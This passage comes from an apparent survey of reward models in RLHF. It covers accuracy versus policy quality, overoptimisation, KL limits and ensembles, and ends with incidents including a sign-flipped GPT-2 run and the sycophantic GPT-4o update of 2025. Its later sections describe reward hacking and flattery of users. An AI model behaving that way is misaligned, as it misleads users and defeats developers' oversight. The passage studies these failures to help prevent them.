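The smallest reward model's results looked considerably better without the adjustment for style than with it. Its training curves suggest that this was because the policy was raising its score by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. Both models are over 90% accurate on RewardBench, so this difference would have been hard to predict from their scores on that test.

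The contrast with Ivison and colleagues arises partly because ArenaHard measures open-ended quality and most of the earlier benchmarks don't. The KL penalty may also contribute. Wang and colleagues' standard recipe has none, but they report that smaller reward models need one, along with some rescaling of the scores, to keep training stable. Ivison and colleagues similarly found that their 70B UltraFeedback reward model still worked well at lower KL coefficients, while the 13B one was more sensitive to the coefficient. A tight limit on how far the policy can move probably makes results from different reward models more similar, because the policy has less room to exploit the differences between them. If so, how much the reward model matters depends partly on how strongly developers optimise the policy against it.

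Wang and colleagues also took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data. Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the reward model's scores became misleading. The prompts mattered here because of their effect on the reward model, so it is somewhat artificial to rank the importance of prompts and reward model separately.

### Seventeen reward models, one policy

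Malik and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark RewardBench 2, also used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models, on the same prompts. The policy was Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning only. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO, and a DPO version trained on Tülu's preference data averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models were built on some version of Tülu 3 and trained on the Tülu preference data, in some cases with other data added. Three more were trained on data in which the researchers deliberately flipped preferences, so that the worse answer counted as better. Another three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It and Tülu 3 8B come from the same base model, but different teams fine-tuned them in different ways. The last two were built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO stage.

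| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Flipped preferences | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Flipped preferences | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Flipped preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on Skywork data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

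(The last two columns cover different benchmarks, so only figures within a column are comparable.)

Guessing gives 25% on most of RewardBench 2, so the flipped reward model that scored 21.9 was close to guessing, and training against it left the policy almost exactly where it started. The flipped model that scored 6.1 had learned to pick wrong answers reliably, and training against it lowered the policy's score by 16 points. That run differed from the successful ones only in the reward model, its training settings and possibly some tuning of PPO. This is strong evidence that a bad enough reward model makes the policy worse.

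Among the nine matched reward models, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better policies. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.6.

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and were the best at picking answers in best-of-16, yet PPO gained at most 2.3 points with them, compared with about 6 for the matched ones. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues used a smaller KL coefficient, and they don't establish its cause. Reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, but this bias seems too small to explain the loss of most of the benefit. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a reward model at the top of the leaderboard to one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

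Chang and colleagues did download one for Rufus-Air, and their policy improved, so a mismatch isn't always fatal.

### Is there a threshold?

The first four rows of that table suggest that improving the reward model helps the policy a lot up to some level of quality, and almost not at all beyond it. In these runs, that level is somewhere between 42 and 50 on RewardBench 2.

Wang and colleagues also found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained policies badly, but that the highest scorer did not always train the best policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models against several reward models and then had people vote on the answers on Chatbot Arena. They report that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results. This evidence deserves extra weight because people judged the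 answers, whereas most of the other studies rely on benchmarks, language-model judges or a second reward model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of quality by training ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels. They used each model in turn as the "true" reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward the proxy delivered. If training directly on the true reward raised it by 10 points and training on the proxy raised it by 6, the proxy delivered 60%. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.64 under PPO and 0.75 under best-of-N. Proxies of similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

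So accuracy does help predict outcomes, especially when reward models are far apart in accuracy. A correlation of 0.64 means that accuracy accounts for about 40% of the variation in outcomes, in an experiment where the researchers deliberately varied accuracy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, arguing that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones do. Their experiments give limited support for this. They used T5 models, which are small and old, on one dataset of long answers to factual questions. Their reward models differed in training time as well as accuracy, so either could have affected the results. They also scored the final policies with three other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones under test. Reward models with that error rate may miss the improvement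 in a policy trained with a slightly more accurate reward model.

The threshold itself should also be treated with caution. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, across various settings, as a developer would, but this hides any case where a reward model quickly raises the policy's score and then lowers it. Their nine good results also cluster around the DPO score of 60.3, so perhaps no reward model could have taken this policy much higher on these benchmarks with these prompts. Such a limit would flatten the top of the curve just as a threshold in the reward model would.

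A threshold also doesn't explain the last five reward models in the table. They scored well above 50 on RewardBench 2 but still produced much worse policies, so they lacked something the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Accurate but flat

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between them are large enough to train on. Suppose one reward model scores the three flatmate replies 2.1, 0.6 and −3, and another scores them 0.002, 0.001 and 0. Both rank the replies correctly, but the second model's gaps are too small to change the policy much.

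Razin and colleagues work this out in terms of reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a particular policy writes to a prompt. A case with two answers shows the mechanism. Let the policy write the calm opening with probability p and the generic tips otherwise, and let d be the difference between their scores. The policy's average score is then the score for the tips plus p × d. A language model doesn't set p directly but through an internal number θ, with p = σ(θ). The slope of the average score as θ changes, and the variance of the scores, are

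slope = p(1 − p) · d
variance = p(1 − p) · d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the slope is 0.225. If d is a hundred times smaller, so is the slope, and each training step moves the policy a hundredth as far. The slope also shrinks when p is close to 0 or 1. If the policy writes the calm opening only one time in a thousand, the slope is about 0.0009, even though the reward model still scores that answer 0.9 higher. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

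Their main theorem extends this to language models in general. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, then the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for any measure of reward, including the true quality of the answers, and however accurate the reward model is. The proof rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small along with the slope, so the slope can't grow quickly.

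Two further theorems apply to a simplified setting where every possible answer has its own adjustable number. The first is that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one that improves it fast. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model scores a single very good answer far above all the others, which it ranks in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%, but training still leads the policy to the good answer. The second theorem is that the better of two reward models for one starting policy can be the worse for another, because answers that are common under one policy may be very rare under the other.

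Both reward models are extreme examples that nobody would build on purpose. They prove that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, but they don't show how often flatness is the problem in practice.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a small language model, Pythia 2.8B. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality, and trained five reward models on its judgements. For each model, they varied the share of prompts whose comparisons came from the policy's own answers. The remaining comparisons came from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, which ranked every answer correctly but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale to keep the comparison fair. The table shows three of the five trained reward models.

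| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy's answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. More surprisingly, for the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. The next section covers this problem.

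After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative sign means little, because the set included a perfectly accurate reward model that the researchers had deliberately given low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Variance determines how fast the policy changes, and accuracy keeps those changes directed towards better answers.

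A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. Which reward model gave the best result again depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality, since high variance does not help when the score favours worse responses.

This helps to explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results so much better than PPO results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and performance with best-of-16. Best-of-N picks the top-scoring answer from a list, so it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for this. PPO also needs usable gaps between the scores of answers that the policy writes.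 Low variance might also have held back the reward models built on Llama Instruct, but this is a guess.

Wang and colleagues divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which widens small gaps between scores. This also magnifies random errors, so a reward model that can barely distinguish the policy's answers will still give poor guidance.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a reason that stops working once training begins. Lai and colleagues give the example of someone who froze during a presentation and asks for comfort. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model that prefers the first because of its bullet points is marked correct on an accuracy test, but a policy trained against it can then earn the same reward by adding bullet points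 to a cold reply.

An ordinary reward model gives a score without readable reasons. Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. They compared two, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each one. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark results collapsed with RRM-32B as the judge, while they kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

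The written judgements did differ. Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro check whether each one identified the same reasons as a reference judgement. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was wider on the human votes from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, at 62% against 37%.

Across all the reward models they had used for training, the correlation on HelpSteer3 between accuracy and the policy's later performance was only 0.37. It was 0.95 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons also matched the reference. The other two benchmarks showed a similar contrast.

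The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The comparison seems to involve only seven reward models, all with accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, and any correlation over such a narrow range is fragile. RRM-32B alone also accounts for much of the weak correlation with accuracy on HelpSteer3, which is about 0.8 when calculated from the published scores of the other six models. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference judgements or compiled them from human reviews, so "sound reasoning" here partly means reasoning like Gemini's, although Lai and colleagues did check its decisions against those of human annotators. The collapse under RRM-32B is still real, and the model's accuracy did not predict it.

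They also tried to fix the problem by training reward models to give the right verdict for the right reasons. The usual method rewards only the verdict. Applied to Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose from 40% to 47%. Rewarding the verdict only when the reasons matched gave 76.3% accuracy and cut that share to 29%.

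The difference carried over to the policy, which averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks before RLHF, 59.4 after RLHF with the reward model trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 with the one trained on reasons as well. Accuracy may explain part of this gap, since the second reward model scored 92.0% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2 and the first scored 88.1%. On the other two accuracy benchmarks, though, they were less than a point apart. Improving a reward model that is already fairly accurate can therefore still produce a better policy, even when some accuracy tests show almost no difference.

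## What happens under heavy optimisation of a flawed score?

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on learned reward models improved quickly, then levelled off, and some got worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means training so hard on an imperfect score, the proxy reward, that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

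### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a policy writes N answers to the flatmate question. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One reward model scores each answer at its true quality plus a random error of the same typical size. The highest-scoring answer is usually good, but the model has usually overrated it. On average, half of its score is quality and half is error.

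A second reward model scores 99 answers in 100 perfectly. The other contains something odd, such as an invented quotation from a relationship counsellor, and the model gives it a 6 although its true quality is −1. The table shows the average score and true quality of the answer each model picks.

| Answers sampled | Random errors: score | Random errors: quality | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: quality |
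|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.39 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.00 | −1.00 |

Random errors make the score overstate quality, but quality still rises with every increase in N, the number of answers to choose from. With the rare flaw, quality peaks at around 16 answers and then falls well below that of an answer picked at random, while the score keeps rising. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the model with the rare flaw is right on about 98% of random pairs of answers, compared with 75% for the model with random errors.

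Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because it changes which answers the policy writes. An odd feature that appeared once in a hundred answers can become common if it scores well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe training as pushing the policy towards kinds of answer that the scorer's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

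*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may not lead to the best policy. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on the answers it was trained on, and a different fit may be better for the answers the policy gives later in training.

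### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the rest, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards.

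The gold reward rose and then fell. Two short formulas describe the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let a and b be constants fitted to each experiment.

gold reward with best-of-N = d(a − b·d)
gold reward with reinforcement learning = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a measures how much the first steps of optimisation improve true quality, and b measures how quickly the gains shrink. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then checked that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite, but they found no formula that fitted better.

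When a = 1 and b = 0.3 in the second formula, the slope of the curve is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, or 2.33. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = 10.3, where it is about 3.1. It returns to zero when log d = a/b, at about d = 28.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0.0 |

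Stopping early loses little of the available gain on this curve. At a KL divergence of 25, less than a quarter of the divergence at the peak, the policy already has 84% of the peak gain. Optimising too far loses much more, and a developer who watches only the proxy reward won't notice, because that reward keeps rising.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew. A small change in b moves the peak a long way because its position depends exponentially on a/b. In the example, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. This fits the suggestion in the last section that the choice of reward model matters more when developers optimise harder against it.

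More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement, but one pass through 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy. Both reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy faster, as one might have expected of a more capable policy, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and expected none of their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the scorer.

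### What the KL penalty did

Surprisingly, the KL penalty, which is supposed to protect against overoptimisation, did not improve the gold reward that policies reached at any given KL divergence, though it did raise their proxy reward. The penalty made training settle sooner, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

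They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest possible rise in reward for each amount of KL divergence and compares real methods with it. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the limit throughout, though at the high end this required sampling nearly 10,000 answers per prompt. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt) fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation, and a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too tight or too loose for another.

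### How gold is the gold reward?

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a wrong answer gets a higher gold reward than the right one, which shows the weak point of their method. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy reward model to choose among its answers. The proxy's top-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an explanation that a pothole lets water in and damages vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55.

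The gold reward model has errors of its own. These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not how far the gold model's choices depart from what people want. If the gold model favours long or flattering answers, those answers count as real improvements. The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its errors. Both problems suggest that the curves understate the damage from overoptimisation when the labellers are people.

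### How much improvement can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Three researchers at MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain they can achieve grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The argument starts by assuming that answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then on average at most σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those suit any given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so no method can do better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. The KL limit K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), because picking the best of n answers produces a KL divergence of about log n. The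 gain can't exceed the lower of these two caps. The researchers also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound.

They tested the prediction about data with a newer version of Gao's set-up. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

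For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms in that experiment. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the square-root form had a small but statistically significant advantage. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to between 95% and 96%.

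Extra comparisons therefore bring quickly diminishing returns. Where data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. The gain grows with the square root of log M, so a hundred times as many labels increases it by about 22%. The increase is larger if few of the compared answers bear on a given prompt, at about 41% when p is 1 in 100.

The advice is to set K near log(pM). A lower limit allows less optimisation than the data could support, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. If p is close to 1, the limit is a KL divergence of about 9 for 10,000 comparisons and 14 for a million.

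Applying those numbers directly to PPO would be a mistake. In the example in the first section, an answer whose 100 tokens had each become twice as likely had a log ratio of 69, and the best point on the reinforcement learning curve above was at 106. The researchers tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, both of which use KL divergence efficiently, but they trained no policies and used no human labels. The rule that K should grow with the logarithm of the data may well carry over to reinforcement learning, but the constant would have to come from experiment. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent, whereas a real reward model can learn from one answer about similar ones, and p captures this only crudely.

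### When a KL limit cannot help

A KL limit penalises unusual answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that with probability 10/t it writes an answer whose score is too high by more than t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more. In the heavy-tailed case, the reference policy writes such an answer with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability e^(−t). The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in each case.

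| Size of error, t | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can get the same reward from ever rarer and more extreme errors while its KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero. True quality doesn't improve, because nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before. No KL limit above zero excludes such a policy, and a KL penalty does little to prevent it. With a light tail, larger errors are so improbable that relying on them never reduces the divergence.

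The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly, but the best they found was useless to a policy under a KL limit. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by more than 13. A more powerful search might find text that a policy could exploit, but for now this failure looks unlikely in ordinary reward models. Developers can also rule it out by capping the reward.

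Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. The scores they tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer worse. The rare flaw in the first table is an example. Its error is never larger than 7, so there is no heavy tail, but every overrated answer is bad. A KL limit helps there only by ending the search before it finds many of these answers.

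### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Developers can therefore train several and average their scores, which is called an ensemble. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. With J models whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the average has the same error variance as this many independent models:

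J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured the errors of learned judges against a separate judge and found that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

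In a further test, five judges were used to pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems, with the correct answer as the gold standard. A very small language model wrote the answers and got only 3% of them right. Perfect selection would have found a correct answer for about 37% of the test problems. The best single judge found one for 7.5% and the average of all five for 10%, a difference too small to be sure of with 120 problems. The full ensemble beat the average single judge by about 3 percentage points, and its scores overstated the quality of the selected answers by clearly less. The ensemble therefore helped, but it still missed most of the achievable gain.

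Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one the gold reward would produce, but only if the models' errors average out to zero. Otherwise, the policy it approaches is shaped by the error they share. Developers often fine-tune all the members of an ensemble from one base model on the same comparisons, so shared mistakes are likely. For example, if every labeller group prefers long answers, every member will learn to score them higher. Disagreement between the members can't reveal a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can identify an error they all make.

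Cautious scoring uses the same set of models but takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. If three models score a reply 4.0, 3.9 and −1.0, the average is 2.3 and the lowest is −1.0. In Afrin and Shihab's test on 120 problems, each cautious method found a correct answer for 10.8%, against 10% for the plain average. The difference is one problem, and no method of combining the scores was reliably better than averaging.

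An ensemble also takes a lot of compute, since every model has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews research on versions that need less, including networks with a shared body and several output layers. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network. According to *PIRA* (2025), this makes scores more stable when the answers differ from the training data.

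*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared all three methods over four rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new proxy. They then rewarded the policy with the newest proxy alone, the average score of all the proxies so far, their lowest score, or a single network made by averaging their parameters.

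With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest proxy, and averaging the parameters made a difference only at moderate KL divergences. With proxies of 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to the best method in the study. These are tiny models, and each proxy was trained on a different round's answers, which isn't how developers usually build an ensemble. The results suggest that combining reward models helps more when each one is reasonably good.

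### Labelling the policy's own answers

The best method in Wolf's study was to collect new labels each round and train one reward model on all the labels collected so far. New labels address the cause of the problem because they cover the kind of answer the policy now writes.

Gao and colleagues had predicted how much this should help. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. On the example curve at d = 10.3, going from one round to two would add 2.1, from two to three 1.3, and from three to four 0.9. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

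Wolf and colleagues also found a large benefit that tailed off. After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, however they combined the data. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling all the labels helped more than training on the latest ones alone or sampling from all the rounds to keep the dataset the same size. Developers have done something similar with human labellers, as when Meta collected comparisons every week for Llama 2.

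The most reliable approach was to train a new policy from the supervised model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model.

Fresh labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get part of their benefit by reusing old ones. They pause training, compute how much more likely each labelled answer has become under the current policy, and retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons between answers that the policy now favours. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the judge, summaries from ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of their method raised this to 73.6%. In a similar test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.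 On a chatbot dataset, it rose by only about three percentage points.

After each round, their method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. A separate set of single runs on the summaries shows how much this change contributes.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
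| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the gain came from the KL penalty, with the original reward model still in place. The reweighting was very gentle. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Loosening the ordinary KL penalty also improved PPO, though not to the level of the full method. Much of the improvement in these runs therefore came from letting the policy move further, because the standard settings had stopped it while the score was still good enough to follow.

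## What has gone wrong in practice?

In experiments on overoptimisation, researchers can tell that training has gone wrong because they also measure a gold reward. Developers of real systems don't have one, so they usually discover a faulty reward when somebody notices odd behaviour and traces its cause, which is not always the reward model.

### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least.

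That mistake would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. The full reward for an answer includes the KL penalty:

R = r − β log( π / π_ref )

Reversing the sign of R gives −r + β log( π / π_ref ), which rewards the policy for writing text that the original model would almost never write. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper doesn't give the arithmetic, but the two reversals of the penalty presumably cancelled out and left this:

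−r − β log( π / π_ref )

This reward favours the worst text that is still fluent. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a faulty run.

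The reward model itself worked. It had learned what labellers disliked, and the policy used that knowledge in reverse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was training ChatGPT on several rewards at once, covering such things as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a change to this mixture made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

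The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users, like labellers, also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update included other changes, such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

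OpenAI has not published the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the policy starts out equally likely to reply with flattery or frank advice. The main reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 lower, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 higher. The table shows how the best policy behaves at β = 0.1 for different mixtures of the two rewards.

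| Weight on thumbs reward | Weight on main reward | Combined advantage of flattery | How often the policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 92% |

Neither reward changes from row to row. In this example, flattery becomes the more common reply once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight.

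OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test couldn't easily detect it, because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward was also based on users' ratings.

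Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI writes that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a somewhat different account. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. According to three employees, that team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If so, OpenAI released the model even though testing by hand had found the fault.

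The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

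The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that the teams investigating HH found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI's longer account says only that several of the changes may have contributed.

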